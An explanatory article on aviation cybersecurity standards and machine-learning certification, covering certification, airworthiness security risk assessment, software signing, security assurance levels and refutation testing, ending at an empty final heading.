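# Aeronautical cybersecurity standards and the assurance of machine-learning systems

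## Aircraft certification and the groups that write the standards

Aeronautical cybersecurity standards set out how manufacturers, suppliers and airlines should protect aircraft, and the ground systems they exchange data with, against deliberate electronic attack. Committees of engineers in Europe and North America have been writing these standards since the mid-2000s. In 2019 other committees began work on a standard for aircraft functions built with machine learning, whose behaviour is derived from examples rather than written by a programmer. That standard mainly addresses unintentional errors, such as wrong labels, kinds of weather missing from the examples, or a training run that went badly. Deliberate tampering with the examples, the finished model or what the aircraft's camera captures is a problem for both groups of committees.

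### How a regulator approves a design

Before an airliner can carry passengers, an aviation authority has to approve its design. This authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, first agrees with the authority on which rules apply to the aircraft. It then shows that the design meets each rule, using analyses, test results, and records of how its engineers worked. The authority examines this evidence and, if satisfied, issues a type certificate, which covers every aircraft built to that design.

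EASA's rules for large aeroplanes are in CS-25, and the paragraph that matters most for onboard systems is CS 25.1309. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises it and a neighbouring paragraph as requiring a system to safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. The rules give little detail on how to achieve this, so developers use a *means of compliance*, which is a method, often an industry standard, that a regulator accepts as showing that a design meets a rule. EASA accepts ED-12C/DO-178C for software and ED-80/DO-254 for electronic hardware. An applicant may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it is good enough.

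Only some committee documents can serve as a means of compliance. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation, labels its standards ED and its reports ER. Its American counterpart, RTCA, uses DO for standards and RR for reports. RTCA and EUROCAE's *EUROCAE WG-72 Meeting #80 / RTCA SC-216 Meeting #81 Joint Plenary* (2025), the minutes of a committee meeting, records the FAA's position that only an ED or a DO is acceptable, because the authority needs a consensus standard to cite. An ER on a new danger therefore gives applicants advice but gives the authority no standard to hold them to. The third body, SAE International, writes for the car industry as well as for aviation. It uses ARP for aerospace recommended practices, AIR for information reports, and JA for documents that aerospace shares with other vehicle industries. One text often carries two labels, as ED-12C/DO-178C does.

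### Failure conditions and development assurance levels

Safety work on a new aircraft starts with its functions, before anyone has chosen a computer or a sensor. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, such as show altitude or brake on the runway, and ask what would happen if each function were lost or went wrong. Each answer is a *failure condition*, an effect on the aircraft or its occupants caused by failures or errors. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by specialists from Airbus, Thales, Safran and other French firms and institutes, describes how this exercise, the functional hazard assessment, ranks every failure condition by severity as no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A catastrophic condition would typically kill many people and destroy the aircraft. A hazardous one might kill or badly injure a few people,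 or leave the crew barely able to cope. A major one noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work.

More severe failure conditions must be rarer, and EASA's guidance to CS 25.1309 sets a maximum probability per flight hour for each level of severity. As an illustration of scale, a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year would fly three million hours a year in total.

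| Failure condition | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Most occurrences expected in the fleet | Usual starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | 30 a year | DAL C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | about one every three years | DAL B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | about one every 330 years | DAL A |

Regulators derived the figure of one in a billion from fairly rough estimates. At the time, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million flight hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has around a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided by a hundred to get the figure for each.

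Targets like these suit parts that wear out or break at random. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours on average, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. But a programming mistake is in every copy of the software from the first day. Two computers that run the same faulty program will fail together, so multiplying their failure probabilities gives a meaningless answer.

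The industry addresses mistakes of this kind by controlling how rigorous the development work must be. This rigour is graded by *development assurance level* (DAL), from A, the highest, to E. The level depends on the severity of the failure condition (minor conditions lead to D, and those with no safety effect to E). Delseny and colleagues note that it also depends on the system's architecture, since a well-separated backup can lower the level required of an individual component. At higher levels, engineers have more to demonstrate, and someone independent must check more of their work.

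A DAL also depends on the aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, a catastrophic failure condition leads to DAL A on a large passenger aircraft but may call only for DAL C on many light aircraft. The first issue of the new machine-learning standard stops at DAL C, so the severity of the failure conditions it covers depends on the aircraft.

### What a machine-learning component consists of

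Vidot and colleagues use the example of a camera system that finds the runway during an approach to show that some functions can't be fully specified in advance. Nobody can describe, in words or in a formal model, every way a runway can appear in different light and weather and through imperfect sensors. Engineers therefore can't follow the usual method of writing down what a runway looks like and programming a detector to match. Instead, they collect pictures, perhaps millions of them, and train an algorithm to recognize runways from them.

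The pictures are the *training data*. In supervised learning, the kind that concerns aviation first, each picture has a label with the right answer, such as the position of the runway's corners. The engineers clean the data, throw out bad samples, and split the rest into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model, the validation set to choose settings such as the model's size, and the test set to measure how the model does on pictures not used to build it.

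The *model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a picture x with correct label u, a model with weights θ computes an answer h_θ(x). Training is a search for a θ that brings h_θ(x) as close as possible to u across the training set. Delseny and colleagues give three reasons why the result will still fall short of the ideal: there may be no weights that reproduce the true relationship between pictures and labels, the training set is only a sample of the world, and the search may stop at weights that are good but not the best available.

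When the engineers are satisfied with the model, they freeze its weights and load them onto a computer in the aircraft, together with the software that prepares the camera's pictures and runs the arithmetic. In flight, the camera supplies inputs, the model turns each into an output, and the weights stay the same. Given the same picture, a frozen detector of this sort should return the same answer each time, apart from small effects of computer arithmetic and timing. EUROCAE's WG-114 page, which describes the European half of the artificial-intelligence committee, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for a frozen model. The chance is mostly in the training, where another run or another sample of pictures would have produced different weights. The main problem is that a slightly different picture can get a very different answer, and nobody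 can tell from the weights when this will happen.

Under the existing software standard, engineers trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to code, to show that the program contains everything it should and nothing extra. They cannot trace the weights of a machine-learning model this way. As Vidot and colleagues point out, engineers therefore lose their usual argument that the software is complete and much of their assurance that it will do nothing unintended.

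The standards begin with models that finish training before the aircraft enters service, which is called offline learning. Delseny and colleagues and Vidot and colleagues both restrict themselves to it, and Vidot and colleagues expect that under this restriction the regulations can stay as they are and only the means of compliance need to change. The restriction exists because an authority can examine a frozen model, whereas a model that kept learning in service would change after the examination. The committee slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) give the same boundary for the first issue of the machine-learning standard and leave techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, to a second issue.

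### Who writes the standards

EUROCAE was founded in 1963 and has about 500 member organisations and some 50 active working groups. It does roughly half of its work jointly with RTCA and a smaller share with SAE. FAA and EASA staff take part in the committees of all three, but none of the three is a regulator. The documents they publish count in certification only once an authority recognises them.

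| Subject | Committees | Set up | Principal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeronautical information security | EUROCAE WG-72 with RTCA SC-216 | 2005 and 2007 | ED-202/DO-326, ED-203/DO-356, ED-204/DO-355 |
| Security of cyber-physical systems in several industries | SAE G-32 | 2019 | JA7496, JA6678, JA6801 |
| Artificial intelligence in aviation | SAE G-34 with EUROCAE WG-114 | 2019 | ED-324/ARP6983 |
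| System safety and development | SAE S-18 with EUROCAE WG-63 | 2002 (WG-63) | ED-79/ARP4754, ED-135/ARP4761 |

WG-63, the oldest of these groups, supplies the framework in which the others work. It works closely with S-18 to write guidance on the development and safety of aircraft, systems and equipment. The failure conditions and DALs described above come from the processes in their documents. WG-63's current programme includes a report on how safety and security affect each other during development.

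EUROCAE then created a working group on security, WG-72, in 2005. On 26 June 2007 RTCA set up its own committee, SC-216, at the request of Boeing, which needed guidance on how to comply with new *special conditions* on information security. A special condition is a requirement that an authority adds for a particular design when existing rules do not adequately cover a novel feature. Until then, safety guidance had not specifically covered onboard networks and data. According to RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 216 Aeronautical Information Systems Security* (2026), applicants and authorities were therefore reaching "non-standardized and potentially inequitable agreements" about what counted as adequate security.

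The 2026 terms, dated 10 March, direct SC-216 to work jointly with WG-72 and list six pairs of European and American standards with identical text. They also set a work programme that runs to March 2029, when a revised DO-356, on airworthiness security methods, is due. According to EUROCAE's *WG-72* page, the group's remit covers airborne systems and the ground systems connected to them, over the whole life of a product. The group commits to specifying security objectives without prescribing solutions, so that its guidelines stay valid as technology changes.

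SAE's G-32 is separate from EUROCAE's WG-72, although both write security standards that an aircraft maker might use. EUROCAE groups often have an American partner, and WG-72's is SC-216, whose terms of reference do not mention G-32. SAE International (2022) announced JA7496, G-32's security engineering plan, as its "first joint aerospace and automotive standard", but "joint" there refers to the two industries.

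G-32 covers cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which computers control physical equipment, such as aircraft, cars, power stations and infusion pumps. In a position paper for NIST, the American government's standards institute, SAE International said the committee had more than 280 members, drawn from medical devices, industrial control and banking as well as aerospace and cars. The committee's charter is to characterise the security risks of such systems, assess their weaknesses and recommend countermeasures in hardware and software, from the start of a project to disposal and across the supply chain. In the same paper, SAE International offered G-32's documents as an "acceptable means of compliance". The phrase is used in aircraft certification, but here it referred to compliance with Executive Order 14028, a 2021 presidential order on cybersecurity. An aircraft manufacturer cannot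 infer from this that EASA or the FAA would accept the same documents for a type certificate. WG-72's standards have a stronger standing because regulators regularly cite them.

The artificial-intelligence committee is the youngest of the joint groups. SAE International (2019) announced G-34 on 19 June 2019, during the Paris Air Show, with an initial focus on systems critical to performing and managing flight. EUROCAE established WG-114 the same month, and the two have worked as one committee. WG-114 is responsible for standards and guides for developing and certifying aeronautical systems that use AI, in aircraft and on the ground. Its first task was to compare existing standards with the way engineers build machine-learning systems, and it planned to release the comparison within six months. The comparison, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021),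 came out after 22 months. The target for the standard itself, ED-324/ARP6983, has also slipped, from the end of 2025 on WG-114's page to June 2026 in the committee's slides of August 2025 and the third quarter of 2026 in EUROCAE's annual report.

That first issue does not cover information security. WG-72 provides expertise to WG-114 and WG-63, and in July 2025 WG-114 approved its own security subgroup.

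## What counts as a security threat to an aircraft

The only deliberate attacks that aircraft design rules cover are those that arrive through electronics and data and could make the flight less safe. Regulators call such an attack an *intentional unauthorised electronic interaction* (IUEI). Airport screening and locked cockpit doors deal with bombs and hijackers.

### Intentional unauthorised electronic interaction

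The American definition of an IUEI comes from RTCA's glossary, and the proposed rule in FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) adopts it. An IUEI is "a circumstance or event with the potential to affect the aircraft" through human action that results from the "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or of aircraft system interfaces. A note to the definition includes malware and the effects of external systems, and excludes physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming.

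Whether an act counts as an IUEI depends on the method, not on whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider. A passenger who breaks into an avionics network through the cabin wifi commits an IUEI. So does a mechanic who knowingly loads altered software from a maintenance laptop, but not one who cuts a bundle of wires. The FAA relies on other federal agencies to address malicious damage by people with physical access, and gives cut wires, contaminated fuel and improper maintenance as examples.

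A mechanic might also unknowingly bring malware aboard on an infected laptop. The definition covers this case because it includes malware and sets no condition about the person who carried it. ASTM's standard for small aeroplanes, F3532, *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* (2023), is more explicit, as its definition of a threat source includes situations that "may mistakenly trigger a vulnerability".

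Radio signals are harder to classify. The definition excludes jamming, which drowns out the GPS signal, but forging GPS sends the receiver well-formed data that is false. ASTM's version of the definition includes forged data, and the FAA lists GPS data among the sources of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Yet ASTM exempts satellite navigation, ground-based navigation aids and ADS-B (the broadcasts in which aircraft report their positions) from its process, because other regulations and guidance already govern those services. A forged satellite signal can therefore be an IUEI that ASTM's process does not require the applicant to analyse. A hostile image in front of a camera is similarly hard to classify, since it also reaches the aircraft through a sensor.

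The last limit is that a threat must affect the aircraft's safety. Stealing passengers' card details from a payment device on board is a crime, but it does not endanger the aircraft, so the FAA leaves such cases to other rules. The FAA would still examine some equipment outside the flight deck, such as in-flight entertainment, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet.

### Threat conditions and failure conditions

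A *threat condition* is an effect on the aeroplane or its occupants that one or more IUEIs cause or contribute to. It is the security counterpart of a failure condition and can look identical to the pilots. If both pilots' screens show an altitude 500 feet too high, the danger is the same whether a programmer made a mistake or an attacker altered the software. Engineers can therefore rate both on the same severity scale, and ASTM has them take a threat condition's rating from the matching entry in the functional hazard assessment.

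A safety engineer can rely on two independent computers almost never failing within the same hour, but an attacker who finds a way into one may use the same route to get into the other in that time. Combinations of failures that a safety engineer can dismiss as too rare may therefore be quite easy for an attacker to cause, so a security analyst cannot simply relabel the list of failure conditions. ASTM similarly notes that connectivity can introduce risks that the traditional safety assessment typically did not examine.

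Engineers also have no equivalent of a failure rate for attacks. According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, there have been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, so engineers have no record from which to estimate the probability of a successful attack per flight hour. Even a record would be of limited use, because attackers change their methods. ASTM instead grades how well the aircraft's protection works.

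### The airworthiness security process

WG-72 and SC-216 set out the process for large aircraft in ED-202A/DO-326A, the *Airworthiness Security Process Specification*, whose American edition dates from August 2014. The applicant writes a plan, defines the security scope and perimeter, and makes preliminary risk assessments. It then chooses and verifies security measures and completes the final risk assessments. It assesses risk both for the aircraft as a whole and for individual systems.

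EUROCAE and RTCA sell the text of ED-202A, so people who haven't bought it know most of its clauses only from secondary sources. GAO compared it with ASTM's practice and NIST's risk framework and identified the themes they share. In all three, developers define the system and its purpose, decide how much security it needs, put measures in place, assess whether these work, document the result, and reassess when the system changes. Although ASTM's practice is a standalone process rather than a summary of ED-202A, its detailed requirements give a fair idea of what each stage involves.

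In a hypothetical airliner, display computers draw the altitude on the pilots' screens, and the supplier occasionally releases new software for them. The airline downloads the software to a server and copies it to a maintenance laptop. A mechanic plugs the laptop into the aircraft and loads the file without removing any equipment, which makes the software *field-loadable*. The FAA lists field-loadable software and maintenance laptops among the sources of vulnerabilities. In this example, an attacker on the airline's network has altered the file.

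#### Plan and scope

Under ASTM's practice, the applicant first determines whether any information enters the aircraft from outside. If information only flows out, a simple statement in the certification plan is enough. Here information also flows in, because ASTM counts any new or updated means of loading software as a connection. The manufacturer therefore writes a *plan for security aspects of certification*, which describes the security work it will do and the evidence it will produce.

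Engineers then draw the *security perimeter*, the boundary between the aircraft's own systems and the people, organisations and outside systems about which the applicant can only make assumptions. The display computers, the onboard network and the loading port are inside the perimeter, while the server, the laptop and the mechanic are outside. The engineers trace each flow of data across the perimeter both physically, through the Ethernet cable between the laptop and the port, and logically, as a software file that the supplier produced and the display computer will install.

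An aircraft-level assessment also covers what else shares the port, because a laptop that can reach the display computers may be able to reach other systems. For this reason, the FAA's proposal has applicants consider systems "separately and in relation to other systems".

An aviation authority can consider access to a port serious enough to order changes to aircraft already in service. National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) describes an FAA directive of 17 February 2026 that requires locks on the network interfaces of certain Bombardier aircraft to prevent unauthorised access. Canada's authority had issued its own directive in January 2025.

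#### Preliminary risk assessment

Next the engineers list the threat conditions and rank them. Altered software that fails to start would leave the screens dark at the gate, where the crew would notice, so its effect might be minor. Altered software that works normally on the ground but adds 500 feet to the altitude shown on both screens during descent could lead the crew to fly into terrain. If the safety engineers have rated a misleading altitude on both screens as catastrophic, this threat condition is catastrophic too.

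For each threat condition, the engineers write at least one *threat scenario*, which describes who attacks, by what path, through which weakness and with what effect. ASTM asks for further work only on hazardous and catastrophic conditions. If the worst threat condition is major or lower, the applicant records this in the preliminary assessment and can stop, as long as the assumptions behind it still hold as the design develops.

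Severity is one half of the judgement about risk. The other half is the *level of threat*, or how readily an attacker could bring the scenario about. ASTM treats this as the converse of how effective the protection is, so better protection means a lower level of threat. A risk is acceptable when the protection reaches the grade that the severity calls for. The minimum grade also depends on the aeroplane's assessment level, which runs from I to IV:

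| Assessment level | Major threat condition (optional) | Hazardous threat condition | Catastrophic threat condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| II | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| III | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| IV | Moderate | High | Very high |

The grades for level IV apply by default, but an authority may allow the lower grades for the other levels if the applicant agrees this with it beforehand. For example, if an attack could have a catastrophic effect and the protection against it is "high", the risk is acceptable on a level III aeroplane but not on a level IV one. ED-203A/DO-356A contains the detailed methods for airliners and the *security assurance levels* (SALs), which grade how rigorously engineers must develop a security measure.

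How to judge the level of threat over time is disputed. The minutes of the committees' December meeting (RTCA, 2025) record a debate about a forthcoming method for airlines, part of a document called ARINC 811. The method bases the likelihood of an attack on what attackers can do now and leaves out how technology may develop. The main defence was that airlines repeat their assessments every six months, so less can change in between. That defence is weaker for a manufacturer, whose design may stay in service for decades.

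#### Security measures

The false altitude is a catastrophic threat condition on an airliner, so by ASTM's general rule it needs "very high" protection. The file may already carry a checksum, a short number computed from its contents that reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who alters the file can compute a new checksum to match. A digital signature protects the file much better. The supplier makes the signature with a secret key and the display computer checks it with a matching public key, so an attacker without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file.

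For the top grade, ASTM requires a layered architecture of security measures, so that no single attack or technique can defeat them all. Engineers check whether the layers are independent (each works without input from the others), diverse (they do not share a design or a weakness) and isolated (a breach of one does not spread to the others).

If the laptop and the display computer both check the signature, anyone who steals the supplier's secret key can defeat both checks. A better second layer, which a stolen key would not help an attacker get past, would be a fingerprint of the genuine file. A fingerprint is a longer kind of checksum that is very hard to forge, and the supplier would send it to the airline by a separate route. A protected part of the display computer, which the new software cannot reach, would compute the fingerprint of the file it received, and the mechanic would compare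 the two.

ASTM requires applicants to consider the consequences if security measures themselves fail. For example, a signature check that wrongly rejected genuine software could keep an airline from installing a safety correction.

#### Verification and final risk assessment

The engineers then test the measures by loading genuine software, which the aircraft should accept, followed by altered and damaged files, which it should refuse. They also simulate system failures that might undermine the protection, such as a loss of power halfway through loading. ASTM requires tests under normal and abnormal conditions. It treats penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in as an attacker would, as useful but optional.

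In the final risk assessment, the engineers compare the protection they have achieved with the protection they need. If it falls short, they return to the stage where the problem arose, such as threat identification if they overlooked a data flow, or the choice of measures if a measure was too weak. On an airliner, the display system's assessment then feeds into the assessment of the whole aircraft.

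According to GAO, FAA engineers review the aircraft's architecture and decide how to address the risks to avionics. The FAA also approves the test plans and examines the results before it certifies the aircraft. If protection depends partly on the airline, the manufacturer supplies guidance and the airline must run an aircraft network security programme.

### Software on its way from the airline to the aircraft

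The attacker in the example altered the file after the supplier had delivered it, and the committees see a gap in the requirements for this stage. In September 2025, Delta gave them a presentation on data loaders, the devices mechanics use to install software. According to the minutes (RTCA, 2025), security requirements between supplier and airline are well covered. Requirements between airline and aircraft, such as controls on the data loader, are missing, as are requirements for data that leaves the aircraft through the loader. At the December meeting, airlines said they struggle to secure their ground equipment, which often lacks access control and has weaknesses that remain after support for a product ends. The committees are revising ED-204/DO-355, their guidance for aircraft in service, with these gaps in mind. Europe's Part-IS rules separately require airlines to manage their own information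 security risks.

Signatures help only if they stay with the software until it reaches the aircraft. The Aerospace Industries Association's *2025 Civil Aviation Cyber Security Annual Report* (2025) describes three existing signing methods, associated with Boeing, Airbus and the company Carillon. An industry subcommittee compared them and agreed that the "crate", the package in which software travels, is only for distribution, and that the aircraft installs only the software parts inside it. A signature on the crate alone would therefore protect the file only until someone at the airline unpacked it, and an attacker could then alter the file on the maintenance laptop without a signature check revealing the change.

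### Revision B of the process standard

SC-216 and WG-72 agreed at their December 2023 meeting to release ED-202B/DO-326B, the successor to ED-202A/DO-326A, for open consultation, according to EASA's *SC-216 / WG-72 Joint Plenary & updates on Information Security Standards*. The following July, Papageorgiou (2024) wrote in *SC-216 / WG-72 Plenary & Information Security Standards Updates* that the text was consolidated and close to publication, and that it incorporated several years of practical experience with cybersecurity in product certification. Neither notice lists the clauses that changed.

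In September 2025, EASA was updating AMC 20-42, its guidance on airworthiness security, to take account of ED-202B, but had no release date. SAE International's report AIR7368 adapts revision A for engines and propellers, and the committee responsible was planning an update for revision B.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

Starting with the Boeing 787, the FAA issued special conditions that required applicants to isolate or protect aircraft systems from unauthorised access and prevent harmful changes to them, whether malicious or inadvertent. Applicants also had to set up procedures to maintain the protection in service. At first they complied by following FAA positions set out in project documents called issue papers. After RTCA published DO-326, DO-355 and DO-356, manufacturers wanted to use those.

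Special conditions could still differ between projects and between authorities, so in December 2014 the FAA asked an advisory committee to recommend a common approach. The committee's working group, which included EASA, proposed a short rule in its August 2016 report. Applicants would have to protect the aeroplane's equipment, systems and networks from IUEIs that could harm its safety, by showing that they had identified, assessed and "mitigated as necessary" the security risks. They would also have to provide instructions for keeping the protection effective.

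EASA was the first to make this a general requirement. On 1 July 2020 it amended its specifications for small and large aeroplanes, rotorcraft, engines and propellers. The requirement for large aeroplanes is CS 25.1319, and AMC 20-42 gives applicants an accepted way to meet it using the ED-202 family of standards.

The FAA's proposal, published on 21 August 2024, would add 14 CFR 25.1319 for large aeroplanes, 33.28(n) for engines and 35.23(f) for propellers. The FAA expects little change for applicants because the rule would keep the existing substantive requirements and methods of compliance. An industry representative told AIN much the same, calling the proposal "an efficiency rule". The accompanying advisory circular, AC 20-200, will refer applicants to the standards of SC-216 and WG-72. It will also mention security logging, which is not in the proposal.

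The final rule has been delayed repeatedly. In September 2025 the FAA told the committees to expect it in March 2026. In December the agency was still aiming for late in the first quarter and cited a government shutdown. The Aerospace Industries Association expected publication in the second half of 2026. *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on the regulatory blog Chemical Facility Security News, noted on 1 June 2026 that the FAA had not yet submitted a final rule to the White House budget office. In mid-July GAO still described the rule as a proposal.

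The FAA's security rule is not on the federal list of rules under White House review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, which has entries up to 21 October 2026. The FAA has most likely still not submitted the rule, though it would also be missing from the list if a review had begun and ended over the summer.

For now the FAA continues to issue special conditions, including one published on 1 June 2026 for Honeywell's changes to the electronic systems of the Boeing 757-200. The delay also affects other countries. Canada plans to adopt the American rule after publication, possibly within six months. Brazil will consider adopting it and is using special conditions in the meantime.

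### The route for small aircraft

The FAA's proposal does not cover small aeroplanes or helicopters, because the agency considers its existing rules for them sufficient. Applicants can show compliance with those rules with either the RTCA standards or ASTM F3532. ASTM published a new edition of F3532 on 29 August 2025. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, the FAA and EASA both intend to accept that edition for small aeroplanes at levels I to III, and the FAA has accepted the 2022 edition for level IV as well.

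EASA planned to change its small-aeroplane guidance to direct applicants for level IV aeroplanes to AMC 20-42 instead. The association expected this change in the first half of 2026. Under the same change, applicants for certification level 1 aeroplanes that fly only under visual flight rules would not have to consider cybersecurity threats as a source of malfunction.

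## Security assurance in the WG-72 and G-32 standards

A manufacturer that adds a signature check to its display computers still has to persuade the authority that the check works. Tests with genuine and altered files help, but they cover only the attacks the testers thought of. WG-72 and G-32 have each written methods for gaining confidence in a security measure. WG-72's method involves grading each measure and having engineers attack it, while G-32 focuses more on where software and hardware come from.

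### Effectiveness and assurance

WG-72 sets out its method in ED-203A/DO-356A, *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations*. Like ED-202A, it is a paid document known mostly through secondary sources. *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021) quotes many of its clauses, and security testers who work with it have described others.

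Under ED-203A, engineers judge a security measure's effectiveness separately from their assurance in it. Effectiveness is how hard the measure would be to defeat if it worked exactly as designed, and assurance is how much reason there is to believe it does.

Suppose the aircraft's loading port asked for a four-digit code, and the supplier had written its software without a mistake. Assurance would be high, but an attacker who tried one code a second would get through all 10,000 in under three hours. A digital signature has the opposite problem if the code that checks it is faulty. Nobody can forge a good signature in practice, but an attacker doesn't need to if the check accidentally accepts unsigned files.

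To score effectiveness, engineers draw the paths an attacker could take and assess each weakness and each protection along them. Lomas (2025), in *Pen testing avionics under ED-203a*, lists three things they consider:

- whether the attacker can prepare from public information or needs inside knowledge
- whether the attack is possible at any time or only in certain phases of flight
- whether it takes an expert with purpose-built tools or a layperson with standard ones

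The resulting protection score runs from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). An attacker who has taken over one device may use it to reach another, so engineers must analyze every such step before judging the remaining risk.

Assurance has its own scale, the *security assurance level* (SAL), which according to Lomas runs from 0 to 3, with 3 the strongest. Each level corresponds to a set of security objectives in ED-203A. (Butcher mentions a level 4 measure in one example, which is probably a slip.)

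Older guidance did not distinguish as clearly between how robust a security measure is and how much confidence its development deserves. Ministero della Difesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), guidance from the Italian military airworthiness authority that draws on the first edition of DO-356, uses a single assurance level, from E to A, for both. A reader can't tell from this level whether a measure is weak or engineers have barely examined it.

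### How a measure gets its level

The SAL of a measure depends on the severity of the threat conditions it guards against. Lomas writes that ED-203A is mandatory for systems whose threat conditions are major or worse. ASTM's practice for small aeroplanes is more lenient, because it lets an applicant stop if the worst threat condition is major.

Wind River, a supplier of avionics software, explains in *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems* that engineers assign a SAL to each security measure. One asset will usually need several measures. The standard does not say how many, but it has a matrix of acceptable risks to help engineers decide whether they have enough. In the display example, the signature check and the separate fingerprint comparison would each have a SAL.

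It is harder to say whether two measures at a lower level can replace one at a higher level. Safety engineers already make similar trades, since a well-separated backup can lower a component's DAL. At a committee meeting in September 2023, the Aerospace Industries Association raised the issue of layered defences against hazardous threat conditions. It suggested either requiring companies to justify leaving layers out or considering "SAL-gebra", apparently a set of rules for combining levels (RTCA, 2023). Any such rules would require the layers to be independent, which would rule out two signature checks that use the same secret key.

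Participants at the same meeting discussed physical protection, such as a lock on the panel that covers the loading port. The association wanted applicants to get credit for locks and procedures if they had evidence that these measures worked, perhaps without assigning the measures a SAL. An FAA representative agreed that a lock reduces exposure, but pointed out that mechanics and crew still have access. The applicant would need evidence that training and procedures control what those people do.

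A SAL also depends on the aircraft in which the security measure is installed, but a supplier can get equipment approved under a technical standard order before any manufacturer has chosen it. According to RTCA's minutes, EASA acknowledged in December 2025 that suppliers find it difficult to get credit for security measures in such equipment, because many of the objectives apply to the whole aircraft. EASA invited the industry to propose a solution.

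### Refutation testing

Engineers normally verify software by testing that it meets each requirement. The signature check, for example, might be required to reject any file whose signature does not match. The program could pass every test of that requirement and still have a fault that no requirement covers, such as crashing when the signature is too long.

ED-203A therefore adds *refutation*, in which engineers act as attackers and try to make the system do something it should not. If competent people try hard and fail, that is evidence that the security measure works. Butcher quotes the standard as saying that refutation, as an alternative to exhaustive testing, can show to "an acceptable level of confidence" that unwanted behaviour cannot happen. The standard recommends keeping refutation separate from verification, because people who know what a program is meant to do tend to test whether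 it does that.

Three objectives directly concern refutation: engineers must analyse the system for new vulnerabilities, test how exposed those vulnerabilities are, and keep plans and results that account for any discrepancy. Under a related objective, they must identify vulnerabilities in security measures and assets, including commercial products, and evaluate the possible effect on safety. Another requires source code to follow a security coding standard, which discourages the use of risky language features. The paid text specifies exactly which objectives apply to each SAL, but Butcher expects higher levels to need stronger evidence, such as longer test campaigns that exercise more of the program.

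ED-203A names five kinds of refutation activity. The right-hand column below applies each of them to a hypothetical signature check.

| Activity | How it works | What it might find |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testing | Specialists try to read or change something that the measure protects | A debugging port through which they can install software without a signature |
| Fuzzing | A tool generates large numbers of strange inputs and watches for crashes or hangs | A file with an overlong signature that crashes the loader |
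| Static code analysis | A tool examines the source code without running it | A branch of the program that skips the check |
| Dynamic code analysis | A tool monitors the program while it runs | Data written outside the memory reserved for it |
| Formal proof | Engineers state the intended behaviour mathematically, and a tool checks whether the code satisfies it | A calculation that could overflow |

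Butcher recommends combining activities so that one makes up for the limits of another. A supplier might prove its own code free of run-time errors and fuzz a bought-in library that it can't analyse the same way. According to *Aviation Cyber Security*, the blog of Pen Test Partners, the testing firm that published Lomas's article, penetration testers start with simple checks for undocumented subsystems, debugging access left switched on, and commercial components with published flaws.

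#### From bug to vulnerability

Refutation can find bugs that are not vulnerabilities. ED-202A defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness that someone could exploit or accidentally trigger, causing a security breach. For example, a static analyser might find a possible overflow that no attacker can reach, because a filter at the edge of the system removes the data that would cause it.

A judgement that a bug is harmless can go out of date. ED-203A warns that engineers have sometimes known about a defect for years before anyone found a way to exploit it, and that new attacks have reopened flaws that seemed fixed. A later change to the software could also remove the filter. Butcher therefore wants the argument for calling a bug harmless to be as strong as the argument for calling it a vulnerability.

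The simplest response is to fix the bug. Otherwise, engineers record the vulnerability in a *vulnerability dossier* and explain why it is tolerable, for instance because another measure guards against it, something elsewhere in the aircraft limits the harm, or an attack is unlikely enough.

#### How much testing is enough

Refutation has no natural end, whereas verification ends when the engineers have covered all the requirements and enough of the code. HICLASS, a £32 million British aerospace research programme led by Rolls-Royce Control Systems, complained that ED-203A gives no guidance on how much refutation to do or how good it has to be, and Butcher wrote his guide in response.

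He shows why the existing measures of coverage are not enough. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, in which the tests show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. In his example, a set of tests achieves 100% coverage and finds no bugs. When the engineers rerun the same tests but let the program keep its memory from one test to the next, coverage is still 100%, but a buffer overflow appears.

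For fuzzing, he suggests that the applicant agree on starting and stopping criteria beforehand. The stopping criterion depends on how complex the input and the program are, how many tests the hardware can run per second, and the SAL of the measure. A computer that tries 1,000 files a second gets through about 600 million in a week, but even a ten-byte file can have more than a trillion trillion different contents. Many fuzzers therefore search selectively, keeping and further altering any file that makes the program take a new path.

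Whether security testing finds vulnerabilities also depends on the tools and the people, and a poorly planned campaign can miss them. ED-203A allows applicants to qualify tools that could miss a vulnerability, such as static analysers, under the industry's process for checking development tools. It exempts scripts that only carry out attacks.

### A high SAL in a low-DAL system

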